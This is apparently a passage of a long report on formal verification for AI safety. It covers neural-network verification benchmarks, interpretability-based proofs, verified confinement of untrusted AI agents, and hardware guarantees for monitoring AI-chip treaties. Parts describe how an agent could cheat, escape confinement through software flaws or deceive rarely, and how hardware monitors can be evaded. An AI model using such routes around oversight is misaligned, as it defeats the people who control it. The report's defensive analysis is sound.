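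Biology shows how large the gap can be. To prove that an arbitrary DNA sequence is harmless, a verifier would need a model of what it can do in any human body. In 2022 researchers at the University of Illinois simulated 20 minutes in the life of a bacterial cell with a minimal set of genes, whereas a human body has tens of trillions of far more complex cells. The model would also need accurate data about the body it describes. In 2024 scientists published a detailed map of one cubic millimetre of human brain, about a millionth of the whole, and the data filled 1.4 petabytes. The talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* compares the demand for such proofs to asking for "a thousand years of progress in microbiology".

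Defenders of the approach have a good reply to part of this. Physicists know the laws that govern everyday matter, and engineers can use them without simulating every atom. They can design a machine so that its safety is easy to prove, just as SymCrypt's developers wrote its new code in a form that their tools could verify. A guarantee also does not have to cover every kind of harm. Dalrymple and colleagues mention a DNA synthesizer that provably cannot make certain pathogens. A computer can compare each order with a list of forbidden sequences, and a proof can cover that check completely.

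The narrower guarantee also protects against less, because an attacker with a capable AI could look for a dangerous sequence that is not on the prohibited list. The manufacturer could instead permit only approved sequences, which would be much safer but would stop most new research. Between these extremes, somebody has to judge which unfamiliar sequences are dangerous, and that again requires understanding the biology.

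Dalrymple and colleagues also argue more generally that an AI system able to carry out a complicated plan to harm humanity would have to predict the world accurately, so if such systems are possible, accurate world models are too. This is only partly convincing. An attacker needs just one plan that works and can adjust it along the way, while a guarantee has to account for every plan that might work. The predictions inside a dangerous AI system might also be impossible for people to inspect. And if only an AGI can build the necessary models, the guarantees won't be available until after the systems they were supposed to make safe have been built.

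The speaker in *Formal Verification is Overrated* supports using AI to write verified software, but thinks relying on these tools instead of generally capable AI would be uncompetitive, and that verified software is no substitute for other AI safety work. Ammann's thesis is closer to this view than to the claim that there is only one path. Ammann acknowledges that how much AI can contribute to verification still depends on how aligned and reliable the AI is.

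Given these objections, proofs against engineered pandemics or mass manipulation are very unlikely in the next few years. Proofs are still possible for machines that people have deliberately kept simple, such as a lock, a firewall or a switch that cuts power to a computer. Tegmark and Omohundro also recommend starting with well-defined problems like these, but they underestimate how hard the specifications are to write. They consider it "quite easy" to specify that nobody can access a computer without valid credentials, yet the proofs about Signal had to leave out leaks through timing and power use, which can reveal secrets to somebody who has no credentials.

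Even with a perfect proof about a simple machine's design, a buyer still has to check that the physical machine matches that design. The manufacturer could have made a mistake or added a hidden circuit, and taking the device apart to check may destroy it or expose its secrets. Dalrymple and colleagues propose hardware that erases its secret keys when it detects tampering. This would help protect against later alterations, but buyers would still have to trust or inspect the factory.

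## Proofs about neural networks and about the software around them

The hospital robot's backup brake keeps people safe without any proof about the neural network that plans the robot's route. Where no such brake exists, engineers can either prove guarantees about the trained network's outputs or treat the network as untrusted and prove that the ordinary programs that run and confine it work as specified.

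### Bounding what a network can output

A neural network passes numbers through layers of units. A typical unit multiplies its inputs by learned numbers called parameters, adds the results to get a total z, and outputs max(0, z), which replaces negative totals with 0. A specification for a network usually requires that every input in one range produces an output in another.

Take two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between 0 and 1, and let

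y = max(0, x₁−x₂) + max(0, x₂−x₁).

Suppose an engineer wants to prove that y never exceeds 1.5. Each difference lies between −1 and 1, so each term lies between 0 and 1, and adding the ranges gives y at most 2. This is true but too weak, because it ignores the fact that the two terms cannot both be large. Splitting the problem into cases gives a better bound:

1. If x₁ is at least x₂, the second term is 0. Then y = x₁−x₂, which is at most 1.
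2. If x₁ is less than x₂, the first term is 0. Then y = x₂−x₁, which is also at most 1.

So y never exceeds 1, and the inputs 1 and 0 reach that value.

Every unit of this kind has two cases, depending on whether its total is positive, so each extra unit can double the number of combinations. Ten units have 1,024 combinations, and 300 have about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Many of these never occur (in the example, the two units can never both be positive), but a verifier still has to rule them out.

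The best tools split as little as possible by tracking how each value depends on the inputs as well as its range. For z between −1 and 1, max(0, z) is never more than (z+1)/2, a straight line that meets it at both ends. The first term of y is therefore at most (x₁−x₂+1)/2 and the second at most (x₂−x₁+1)/2. The differences cancel in the sum, so the tool can show that y is at most 1 without splitting into cases. In a large network, these straight-line bounds become less precise from layer to layer, so the tool splits a few units and tries again in each case.

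### From aircraft warnings to image classifiers

The best-known early proofs were about ACAS Xu, which advises aircraft how to turn to avoid collisions. The system uses 45 neural networks with 300 units each. Each network takes five numbers describing the situation of the two aircraft and scores five possible instructions. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues published ten properties for these networks. One of them forbids the answer "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. Applying the ten properties to the networks gives 186 separate problems. The original attempts to solve them took from seconds to days, and some did not finish.

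*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that three tools solved all 186 verification problems in July 2026, with a limit of 116 seconds for each. They proved that the network satisfies the property in 139 problems and found an input that violates it in the other 47.

The competition has grown quickly. A year earlier, Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, counted eight teams and 16 regular sets of problems. In 2026 there were 13 tools and 24 regular sets, with 3,373 problems in all. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of them, or 94%. Its results varied widely between sets:

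| What the network does | Parameters | Proved | Refuted | Not settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifies sentences | 4,000 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Advises aircraft (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Classifies images (small vision transformers) | 68,000–76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Predicts settings for a power grid | 4,000–680,000 | 62 | 6 | 1 |
| Classifies images (CIFAR-100) | 2.5–3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 40 |
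| Classifies images (VGGNet-16) | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The property usually proved for an image classifier is robustness, which means that no small change to a particular image changes its label. For the vision transformers, each colour value could change by at most one step on a scale from 0 to 255. Such a proof covers an enormous number of altered images, but all of them look almost identical to the original.

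The difficulty of a proof depends on more than the network's size. VGGNet-16 has about 2,000 times as many parameters as the vision transformers, yet α,β-CROWN settled all 18 of its problems, some of which allowed changes to only a single pixel. Transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, also contain functions that are more complicated than max(0, z) and harder to enclose between straight lines.

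A tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 vision transformer problems, but this result needs checking. The problem set's designers had removed the images for which they found a counterexample, so a tool that always answered "proved" would also have scored 200. Elsewhere in the competition, ACT gave ten answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample.

Seven other tools, including the winner, had at least one such answer. In Lean or Rocq, a small kernel checks every proof, but most network verifiers are large programs whose answers people have to trust. Many also reason about exact numbers, while the network runs with rounded ones, so rounding can change whether a result very close to the limit passes. The organizers hope to eventually require proofs that a separate program can check.

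AI has already made these tools easier to build. Claude Code built Vibecheck over two months under human direction, and the tool came second, settling 3,108 problems with no wrong answers.

Engineers can also train networks to be easier to verify, but this makes them less accurate. One network in the competition was trained to resist changes of up to eight steps per colour value in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. It labels 57% of unaltered test images correctly, compared with well over 90% for ordinary networks, and verifiers could certify only 35% against all such changes.

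### Why language models are harder

The sentence classifiers in the competition come closest to a question about language. One of them has to recognize when a user is asking whether they are talking to a machine. For each sentence, its designers collected rephrasings, used a language model to turn each one into 30 numbers, and drew the smallest box containing the resulting points. The classifier had to give the right answer for every point in the box, and it gave a wrong answer somewhere in 61% of the boxes across the whole set. Many points in the boxes do not correspond to any sentence, so a counterexample may not be something anyone could type. The proofs also do not cover the language model that produced the numbers.

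A proof about every prompt is a far larger problem. GPT-2, a 2019 language model, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so there are about 4 × 10³⁷ possible eight-token prompts. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that a verifier that treats the model as a black box must, in the worst case, try them all. The alternative is to limit the claim to inputs whose structure has a compact description, which ordinary conversation lacks.

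*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) therefore claims only that the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 predicts the same next token under tiny changes to the numbers that represent a prompt. At a change of 0.002, the method certified 40% of 50 samples. It multiplies an estimated error by a safety factor of 2, after a smaller factor certified 54% of samples but let errors through. Testing found no errors with the larger factor, but this does not prove that none exist.

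### Using an explanation to shorten a proof

A verifier could do better with an explanation of how the network works. Mechanistic interpretability tries to provide one by working backwards from a network's parameters to the procedure it has learned. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, turned such explanations into proofs. They trained 151 small transformers to pick the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63. There are about 17 million possible inputs, few enough to run them all, which takes about 2⁴⁷ arithmetic operations per model. The models were right 99.92% of the time on average.

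The researchers found that a model gives each number about 3.4 times as much weight as the next lower one, then copies the number with the most weight. The order of the numbers hardly matters. A proof that uses these facts only has to examine sequences with at most three different numbers and can assume the worst about everything else. This proof took about 2²⁵ operations, roughly four million times fewer than checking every sequence, and still guaranteed an average accuracy of 95.3%. A proof that took more shortcuts needed only 2²¹ operations but guaranteed 70%.

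The guarantee shrinks because no explanation accounts for everything in the network. The unexplained part looks like noise, and a proof has to cover the case where it adds up in the most harmful way. If 100 leftover terms each have size 0.01 and random signs, they typically add up to about 0.1, but the proof has to allow for a total of 1. Gross and colleagues call these "structureless errors" and consider them a key obstacle to larger proofs.

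People also had to devise each of those proofs by hand. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026), a follow-up that Gross also worked on, outlines how to avoid this with a crosscoder, a second network trained to describe the activity in all of a model's layers as a combination of recognizable features. A general recipe would then turn any crosscoder into a proof about its model. The recipe adds up the crosscoder's errors layer by layer, and each layer can magnify the error it receives. If every layer could double the error, an error of 0.001 could exceed 1 after ten layers. For a 33-million-parameter model that writes children's stories, the bound was informative for a single layer of one type but not for the whole model.

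The features may not be reliable enough. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) proved limits on how far such a stand-in can differ from the network it describes. For GPT-2, the gap grew in the later layers. Special training cut the proven gap in one layer by about 90%, but even then only two or three of the 20 strongest features were certain to persist when a sentence was rephrased without changing its meaning. Some of this instability comes from GPT-2 itself, which changed its predicted next word for 21% of the mildest rephrasings. Ladner and Althoff could verify only one layer at a time because current tools cannot handle the full model.

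### Why "does not deceive" has no formal statement

Nobody knows how to write a specification for "this model never deceives people", so better verifiers alone would not be enough to prove it. If the specification required every statement the model makes to be true, the verifier would need a world model covering nearly every subject people discuss. That requirement would also differ from non-deception, because it would forbid honest mistakes and allow true statements chosen to mislead.

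Deception in the ordinary sense depends on what the speaker believes and intends, and on what the listener comes to believe. To write a specification about deception for a network, someone would have to identify which numbers inside it represent a belief or an intention. If researchers found features that seemed to represent beliefs, they could require the model's statements to match them, but the guarantee would be only as good as the features. Ladner and Althoff's results suggest that the features available today are not good enough for this.

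A guarantee about average behaviour, like the ones in compact proofs, would also not rule out rare deception. A model could be honest on 99.9% of test questions and deceive people on the other 0.1%, which might be the questions with the most at stake.

### Rules that hold whatever the model does

An AI agent acts through ordinary software that carries out its requests. *Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) proves that such software enforces its rules whatever action the model returns. The proof represents the model as a procedure that may return any action of the permitted types, so it has to cover all of them.

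Suppose a shop lets an agent issue refunds, up to £500 a day in total. The software keeps a running total t, which starts at 0 each morning. When the agent requests a refund of a positive amount r, the software checks whether t + r is at most 500. If it is, the software pays the refund and adds r to t. Otherwise it does nothing. The total starts within the limit and no request can take it over, so it stays within the limit after any sequence of requests. The argument uses no facts about the agent, so it would still hold if the shop switched to a more capable model or to one that was trying to cheat.

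Moon and Varshney applied this method to PocketFlow, a deliberately small framework for building agents. AI agents wrote the specification, the formal model and the proof in Dafny. Checks rejected specifications that were vacuous or did not distinguish good behaviour from bad. Dafny's compiler then translated the verified version into Python.

The theorem assumes that the agent can affect the outside world only through the verified software. If the agent can reach the network through a flaw in Python or the operating system, the theorem does not apply to what it does that way. Moon and Varshney therefore recommend running the whole framework inside a sandbox, which isolates a program from the rest of the computer.

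Amazon's cloud division uses a language called Cedar to write rules about which users and programs may access what. Fonseca explains in *Full-stack verification is the new trend* that Cedar's developers proved properties of a reference version, first in Dafny and later in Lean, while customers use a separate version written in Rust. The developers test that the two versions agree but have not proved it. They considered running code generated from Lean instead, but decided against it partly because few programmers know Lean.

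### Walls between programs

Sandboxes are good candidates for proof because their main requirement is short: a confined program must not reach anything outside its own area. Checking this by hand is error-prone. One sandbox for ARM processors accepts a program only if all its instructions are on an approved list. *Automated Formal Verification of a Software Fault Isolation System* (2025) reports that earlier versions of this sandbox had security bugs because some approved instructions changed the processor's registers in ways the developers had not expected. The sandbox now has a proof that no program it accepts can read memory outside its own region.

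In *TickTock*, Rindisbacher, Johnson and colleagues tried to verify that Tock, a commercially used operating system for small devices, keeps programs separate from one another. They found several subtle bugs, many of which would have let a malicious application take over the whole system. Tock is written in Rust and uses special hardware to protect memory, but neither had prevented these bugs.

Theorem, the company that worked with Anthropic on the 123 libraries, has proved isolation properties for a sandbox built on xv6, a teaching kernel much simpler than the Linux systems on which most agents run. The seL4 kernel provides verified isolation in real products, but the people who set it up can still undo that isolation. According to its documentation, the integrity theorem does not hold if components meant to be isolated have write access to each other.

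### Sixteen fixes to the Claude Agent SDK

The frameworks that companies use are much bigger than PocketFlow. In September 2026 Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, described using Claude Opus 5.5 on the Claude Agent SDK, Anthropic's toolkit for building agents. Claude rewrote the code as formal models in Lean, and sometimes in TLA+, a language for describing systems in which many things happen at once. A couple of short prompts led to 16 proposed changes that fixed bugs and race conditions, errors that depend on which of two operations finishes first.

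Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, welcome the result but deny that it shows the SDK is correct. The SDK's code is in TypeScript, and the formal models are Claude's interpretation of it, which may be wrong in ways that Lean cannot detect. They cite a case in which Claude had to describe how etcd, a database spread over several machines, keeps its copies in agreement. Claude roughly reproduced the appendix of the paper that introduced the algorithm etcd uses. The description passed every check but had little to do with etcd's code.

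An unfaithful model does much less harm when the aim is to find bugs. Engineers can try to reproduce a suspected bug in the real program, and if it isn't there, they have lost only a few minutes. The 16 fixes are therefore solid evidence that formalization improves agent software, though they don't show how many bugs remain.

### Checking the code that runs the network

A proof about a neural network's parameters assumes that the computer calculates with them correctly. Most of that calculation happens in GPU kernels, which are small programs that run on graphics processors and are unrelated to operating system kernels or proof assistant kernels. Companies spend so much money running GPU kernels that engineers constantly rewrite them for speed, and increasingly have AI do it.

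Testing the faster version is difficult because reordering a calculation can change its rounding. In the usual 32-bit format, adding 1 to 100,000,000 and then subtracting 100,000,000 gives 0, while subtracting before adding 1 gives 1. Testers therefore accept small differences, so they can miss a real mistake that changes the result only slightly.

*Equivalence Checking of ML GPU Kernels* (2025) presents the first tool that proves two GPU kernels equivalent, whether a person, a compiler or a language model wrote the faster one. According to the programme of SPLASH (2026), a programming conference, the calculations the tool can handle include matrix multiplication and several forms of attention, which make up most of a transformer's computation. Checking equivalence also makes specification easy, because the slow, simple kernel serves as the specification, as de Moura proposed for ordinary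 programs.

At a lower level, the start-up SF-Tensor is formalizing Nvidia's PTX language in Lean to prove GPU kernels correct, as Fonseca reports. Compilers translate GPU programs into PTX, an intermediate language that Nvidia's software then turns into instructions for a particular chip. A proof about PTX code can catch mistakes by the programmer and the first compiler, but whether the kernel runs correctly still depends on Nvidia's final translation and on the chip, including its firmware.

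Other projects leave the GPU code unverified and say so. TorchLean lets people define neural networks in Lean, prove properties of them, and then run them on a GPU. TorchLean's *GPU and CUDA Boundaries* states which facts Lean has proved and where users have to trust the GPU code.

Correct kernels ensure that the network people use is the one its developers tested. This matters for safety because developers learn little from evaluating a model if a faulty kernel later changes its answers. But a correct kernel does not make a dangerous network safe, because it only ensures that the network runs as specified.

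### Harm through permitted actions

The refund software guarantees that an untrusted agent can cost the shop at most £500 a day in refunds, so the shop can decide in advance whether it could bear the loss. The agent could still pay the whole £500 to the wrong people every day without breaking the rule.

The shop could add a rule that each refund must match a real order. The software can check this in the shop's own records, and a proof can cover that check. The agent could still refund customers who kept the goods. To prevent that, the software needs data on whether a parcel came back and what was in it, so the guarantee depends on a warehouse worker or a scanner. Each rule that comes closer to what the shop wants also relies on more facts about the world outside the computer.

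Some permissions are too broad for rules like these. An agent that writes software or advises people acts through what it writes, and the same permitted action, such as sending a message, can help or harm depending on what it says. Moon and Varshney state that their method does not cover truthfulness or non-deception. Denying the agent those broad permissions would prevent the harm, but it would also remove most of the reason for using the agent.

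Verified confinement is strongest against harms that a short rule can identify, such as deleting a database, moving large sums of money or copying a model's parameters to another computer. These include some of the worst things an agent could do, and a more capable model would be better at finding flaws in unverified software meant to prevent them. For harm through permitted actions, developers still depend on training, testing and monitoring, none of which comes with a proof that it will work. A proof can ensure that all of an agent's messages pass through a monitor, but if the monitor is a neural network, nobody can yet prove that it will detect the harmful ones.

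## Verified components in AI chips and treaty monitoring

The verified refund software protects a shop from its AI agent, but the owner can replace the software at any time, so other people can't rely on it to constrain the shop. A government that promises to limit AI training has the same power over the chips in data centres it controls, and rival governments want evidence that it is keeping its promise.

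Inspectors could check whether a government is following the rules by examining its models, data and code. But each side wants to keep those secret, and revealing them could help a rival catch up. A neutral third party could examine everything and report only whether the government had complied. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) doubt that the major powers would agree on one. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, they propose hardware that could do the job instead. ARIA commissioned the work, and two of the four researchers, David Dalrymple and Nora Ammann, are the successive directors of its Safeguarded AI programme.

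Software alone could in principle solve the problem, because zero-knowledge proofs, like the certificates that SP1 produces, can show that a computation followed a rule without revealing its data. But IFP's *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification* describes such methods as still "egregiously expensive" for AI.

### A second processor beside the AI chip

The proposed system, flexHEG for short, adds three things to an AI chip:

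- A guarantee processor sits between the AI chip and the outside world. This small general-purpose processor can read the data that passes through, encrypt it, sign statements about it and, if the parties want this, block it.
- A secure enclosure surrounds both chips. The simplest kind shows afterwards that somebody has opened it. A stronger kind erases the secret keys inside, or destroys the AI chip, as soon as its sensors detect an intrusion.
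- An update process lets the parties change the rules on chips already in use, provided that enough of them have signed the new version.

The parties can also use the signed statements without the blocking. For example, a device could certify that training a model took fewer than 10²⁶ operations without revealing the exact number, the model's design or the data.

Adding up operations across several chips is easy to get wrong. Suppose chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends its result and count to chip B. Chip B performs 1,000 more and sends back its result with a total of 3,000. If chip A adds that total to its own 2,000, it reports 5,000 operations when only 3,000 took place. To prevent this, Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, have each device keep a separate count for every chip that contributed. When a device receives a second count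 for the same chip, it keeps the larger one. Chip A's record then shows 2,000 for A and 1,000 for B. A proof could establish that this method never counts an operation twice or leaves out a contributing chip, for any number of chips and any order of messages.

### One rule from its text to its enforcement

Petrie and colleagues suggest capping the number of linked chips as a minimal rule, since small clusters are less dangerous and a determined offender could collect enough unrestricted chips to build one anyway. For example, five governments might agree that nobody may link more than 1,000 AI chips.

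Engineers first have to define "link". If the rule only forbids a chip from exchanging data directly with more than 999 others, a ring of a million chips complies, because each chip exchanges data with only two neighbours. The specification therefore has to count all the chips that data can reach through any chain of links. It also has to limit how fast data can leave the group, or several permitted clusters could work together as a larger one. A proof can show that the specification has certain consequences, such as that no permitted layout joins 1,001 chips by fast links, but not that 1,000 is a safe number.

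Next, engineers write firmware that reads a proposed layout and accepts or rejects it. This step is the best suited to formal verification. A proof could show that the compiled program accepts a layout only if every connected group has at most 1,000 chips.

Suppose the firmware then needs approval from any three of the five governments. Petrie and Aarne give about two dozen lines of pseudocode for checking their signatures. The code computes a short fingerprint of the firmware and goes through the signatures, skipping any from outside the list of approved signers and any repeated signatures from the same signer. It accepts the firmware once it has found three valid signatures. A proof could show that the code never accepts firmware without valid signatures from three different governments. If the programmer had forgotten to skip repeated signatures, one government could approve the firmware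 alone by signing it three times, and the proof would fail.

Code that meets this specification could still accept last year's firmware, which has a cap of 10,000, because that version also has three valid signatures. The specification therefore also has to require a version number that can only increase, a separate safeguard that Petrie and Aarne describe. The theorem has to assume that each government keeps its signing key secret and that nobody can forge a signature. Petrie and Aarne recommend quantum-resistant signatures, and this advice looks even better now that Anthropic and OpenAI have found weaknesses in part of today's cryptography.

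An owner could avoid the new cap by not installing it. Each chip therefore needs a licence, renewed about every three months, that states the oldest permitted firmware version. If the licence has run out or the firmware is too old, the guarantee processor blocks the chip. A proof can cover both checks but has to assume the clock is right. If a device counts processor cycles instead of reading a clock, the owner could save up permitted time by leaving chips switched off.

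When an operator starts a job, enforcement takes four steps:

1. The operator declares which chips will exchange data.
2. Each guarantee processor checks the layout and looks up the public keys of the chips that its own chip may send data to.
3. It creates a random session key and sends it, encrypted, to those chips only.
4. It encrypts everything that its chip sends with the session key.

A 1,001st chip may have a cable to the cluster, but it receives only data it cannot decrypt. A symbolic proof like those about Signal could show that no sequence of messages gives this chip a session key, as long as every guarantee processor runs the approved firmware. A single compromised processor would break that condition and could pass on the keys it holds. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting the fast links between Nvidia H100 chips would take about 3% of each chip's computing power.

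### Why rivals could accept the same proof

American and Chinese officials have little reason to trust each other's reports that some firmware passed its tests, because the testers may have left out the one input that opens a backdoor. With a formal proof, each government can check the proof with software its own engineers wrote, so neither has to trust whoever wrote the proof. Experts on each side still have to read the specification and the formal model of the processor, but these are much shorter than the proof.

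The code for monitoring AI chips can be small. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) contrast Linux, which has millions of lines of code and had over 1,000 reported vulnerabilities in recent years, with open-source hypervisors that have tens of thousands of lines. A hypervisor separates the operating systems running on one machine. An operating system that only monitors AI chips could leave out most drivers and all graphics. Baker and colleagues think such software could be formally verified, and mention seL4 as an example, but they call the work labour-intensive.

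Formal verification had a small part in the 2025 version of the plan for flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, and an even smaller one in the first version. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) says in a footnote that formal verification "may be useful here". AI agents have since verified the xv6 kernel in 102 days, so a proof about a guarantee processor's firmware now looks likely to take months, at least for simple rules.

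More ambitious rules need software that nobody knows how to verify. For example, Petrie and Aarne discuss running a language model beside the AI chip to look for disguised violations.

Formalizing the rules can be harder than proving that the firmware follows them. In Dalrymple's original vision, the devices would enforce the rules without reporting to anyone, and no later update could turn them into surveillance tools. Petrie and colleagues judge this infeasible for early versions. Engineers would need a formal definition of "backdoor" that covers every future rule, and a bottom layer of firmware that nobody could correct later. AI could help prove properties of that layer, but the governments would still have to agree on the definition.

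The parties may also disagree about what the cap on linked chips was for. Some AI models consist of several networks, each handling some of the inputs. A company could train each network on its own cluster of 1,000 chips and combine them afterwards, and every device would correctly report that its cluster was within the limit. Petrie and colleagues think that limits could still work if the parties set them low enough to allow for this, since splitting a model into smaller parts makes it less capable. The purpose of a computation is even harder to regulate, because a device cannot detect whether somebody is looking for software flaws to repair or to exploit.

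### Attacks on the hardware

A verified signature check can fail on a real chip. An attacker can disturb the power supply while the chip checks a signature, so that it continues as if the signature were valid. For that instant, the chip does not behave like its formal model. Designers can make this attack harder by repeating the check.

The enclosure has to keep attackers from getting that close. It can contain a fine conducting mesh whose electrical properties change when somebody drills through it, and charged capacitors that then burn out the AI chip. It also has to let out up to 1,200 watts of heat from each chip. Petrie and Aarne think states can probably defeat the best enclosures available today, at an unknown cost per device. The cost matters because an attacker would have to open thousands of enclosures to get enough chips for a forbidden training run.

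An owner who learns the guarantee processor's secret key through a side channel can also sign false statements without opening the hardware. A formal model can include timing, but modeling everything a chip radiates is much harder. In the talk *flexHEG*, Dalrymple (2025) argued that a sufficiently capable defender can always win in software, but considered it "less clearly possible" to secure hardware against physical and electromagnetic attacks.

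A factory could also build a hidden circuit into a chip whose published design is flawless. To detect this, inspectors can strip a random sample of chips layer by layer and scan each layer with an electron microscope. If the factory has altered one guarantee processor in 100, a sample of 300 will include at least one altered chip with probability 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. If it has altered one in 1,000, the inspectors need to sample about 3,000 for the same probability. At that rate, a million chips would include 1,000 altered ones, which is no more than the cap already allows anyone to link.

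The calculation assumes that inspectors recognize an altered chip when they scan one. Baker and colleagues list the comparison of a scan with the published design as an open research problem. Formal methods could help with part of this comparison by proving that the circuit reconstructed from the scan computes the same thing as the design. Each device could also contain three guarantee processors from different manufacturers and follow the majority, so that one corrupt factory could not control the result.

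### Undeclared chips and six layers of monitoring

A perfect guarantee processor has no effect on AI chips that lack one. A government could keep old chips in a secret data centre or make new ones in a secret factory. Baker and colleagues, who interviewed 18 experts, therefore separate two tasks: checking that a state uses its declared chips as it claims, and checking that it has no others. They consider only projects that use thousands of AI chips for several months. For these they describe six layers of monitoring, each of which could in principle do both jobs:

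| Layer | How it works | Main weakness | What a proof could cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | The chips record and sign what they run | Poor security record, and flawed chips may need replacing | Firmware and record-keeping |
| Network taps | Separate devices sample the data that passes between chips | The strongest versions need redesigned networking hardware | The tap's firmware |
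| Analog sensors | Meters record power use, and trusted computers rerun samples of the declared work | Imprecise | The software, but not what a power reading implies |
| Whistleblower programmes | Employees report violations confidentially | Depends on how many people take part and how loyal they are | Nothing |
| Interviews | Inspectors question employees | People may lie successfully | Nothing |
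| National intelligence | Agencies spy on each other's projects | Third parties cannot easily check the findings | Nothing |

The first layer offers the clearest view of what a chip does, but it has the worst security problems. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 in its own and AMD's technologies for protecting confidential computations. Replacing four million H100 chips because of a flaw that no update can fix would cost about $120 billion. A separate tap or meter is easier to secure because its designers do not have to make it run AI workloads quickly.

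The last three layers need no special hardware, so governments could start using them soon. Large AI projects involve many potential witnesses. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google DeepMind listed 1,254 to Gemini. Employees could also expose attempts to cheat the technical layers, such as a secret change to a chip's design. If each of the three layers had a 50% chance of missing a violation, and they failed independently, all three would miss it one time in eight. In practice their failures would not be independent, because a small, carefully chosen team could evade all three at once. Baker and colleagues warn that such teams will become more practical as AI takes over engineers' work.

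Petrie and colleagues suggest, based on a simple game-theoretic model, that an agreement would be stable even with imperfect monitoring if three conditions hold. Detection must be fast enough that a state that breaks the agreement has at most a 75% chance of winning the race. Both sides must see at least a 10% risk of catastrophe in such a race, and neither can value winning at much more than 1.5 times the existing balance of power.

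A rough calculation gives similar numbers. Suppose the existing balance is worth 1, winning is worth 1.5, and losing and catastrophe are both worth 0. With a 90% chance of avoiding catastrophe and a 75% chance of winning if it is avoided, breaking the agreement is worth 0.9 × 0.75 × 1.5, or about 1.01, almost the break-even point. If faster detection reduced the chance of winning to 50%, breaking the agreement would be worth only about 0.68. The result depends heavily on how much leaders value winning, which monitoring cannot change.

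### Building blocks and location checks

Petrie and colleagues name two existing open-source designs, OpenTitan and Caliptra, as possible bases for the guarantee processor. Both are roots of trust, small circuits that check a computer's firmware before it runs. Because the designs are public, any government can examine them or try to prove things about them. A government would also have to confirm that the finished chip uses the circuit, because a manufacturer could include it as a decoy, as Baker and colleagues point out.

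CHERI, a design from the University of Cambridge and SRI International, would help protect unverified firmware. A CHERI processor stores limits and permissions with every pointer, so it stops a C program from writing past the end of a buffer. Researchers have proved in Isabelle that the instruction set of Morello, Arm's prototype CHERI processor, does not let programs widen their own permissions.

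Nvidia's AI chips may already contain suitable parts. Each chip reportedly has 10 to 40 small RISC-V processors, and Petrie and Aarne write that the security logic on them "appears to be formally verified". A firmware update might turn some of these processors into guarantee processors. But the chip designs are proprietary, so a rival government could not inspect the proof and would have no reason to trust it.

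Most of the recent AI-written proofs concern software that runs on a formal model of a processor. A guarantee processor also needs evidence that its circuits match that model. Baker and colleagues expect AI to make such hardware proofs cheaper, but say formal verification is hard to apply to complex hardware.

American lawmakers are considering a much simpler requirement, location checks for AI chips, which have become a leading proposal for enforcing US export controls. Large-scale chip smuggling undermines those controls, according to CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*. One way to check a chip's location uses the speed of light. A trusted computer sends the chip a random number, which the chip signs and returns. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. Delaying the answer can make the chip seem farther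 away, but not closer. A proof could cover the signing code, but it could not rule out that the chip's owner has extracted its secret key and put it into another device closer to the trusted computer.

The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would require some way of checking where chips are, which could be location signals, inspections or statements by companies. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Nvidia belongs to the association, but its representatives privately told Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, that the company could meet the requirements, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). In November 2026 Congress was considering including the bill in the annual defence act.

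*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version of the bill that a House committee passed in March. That version gives the government up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement and allows "periodic" inspections as one option. Rehman objects that inspections have to be random or at very short notice, because an owner who knows the date can move chips beforehand. This weakness is in the rule's wording, so better hardware would not remove it.

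### Proofs take months and chips take years

Petrie and Aarne wanted flexHEG devices to be ready by 2027, in time for the large data centres planned for this decade. They estimated that adding the hardware to all leading chip designs would take 1 to 4 years. Older chips would then take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to become useless for the most advanced AI, for a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years. If work started in December 2026, both steps would be complete between the second half of 2030 and late 2034. Devices added to existing chips could be ready in 2 to 4 years if the integration went smoothly.

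The estimate for older chips assumes that computing power keeps growing quickly. If the total computing power of Nvidia's chips doubles every ten months, it will be 9 to 26 times as large after 2.7 to 3.9 years, and the old chips will be a small part of it. If growth slows, the old chips will remain a significant part of the total for longer.

AI can speed up the work on firmware and proofs, and probably some of the chip design, but it helps much less with building factories, installing devices in data centres or persuading governments to let rivals inspect them. Funding has also been short. Petrie and Aarne estimate that developing a working system would cost $10 million to $100 million. Baker and colleagues count $4.1 million in research grants for flexHEGs in 2024, and a further $2 million to $10 million expected in 2025 for hardware mechanisms of all kinds.

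The complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem came 26 months after AlphaProof's silver medal, which is less time than the fastest replacement of old chips would take. Governments that want to monitor an agreement before 2030 will therefore have to rely mainly on people, seals, cameras and power meters, and use verified firmware in the few devices they can install by then.

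## Attack and defence since AI learned to find software flaws

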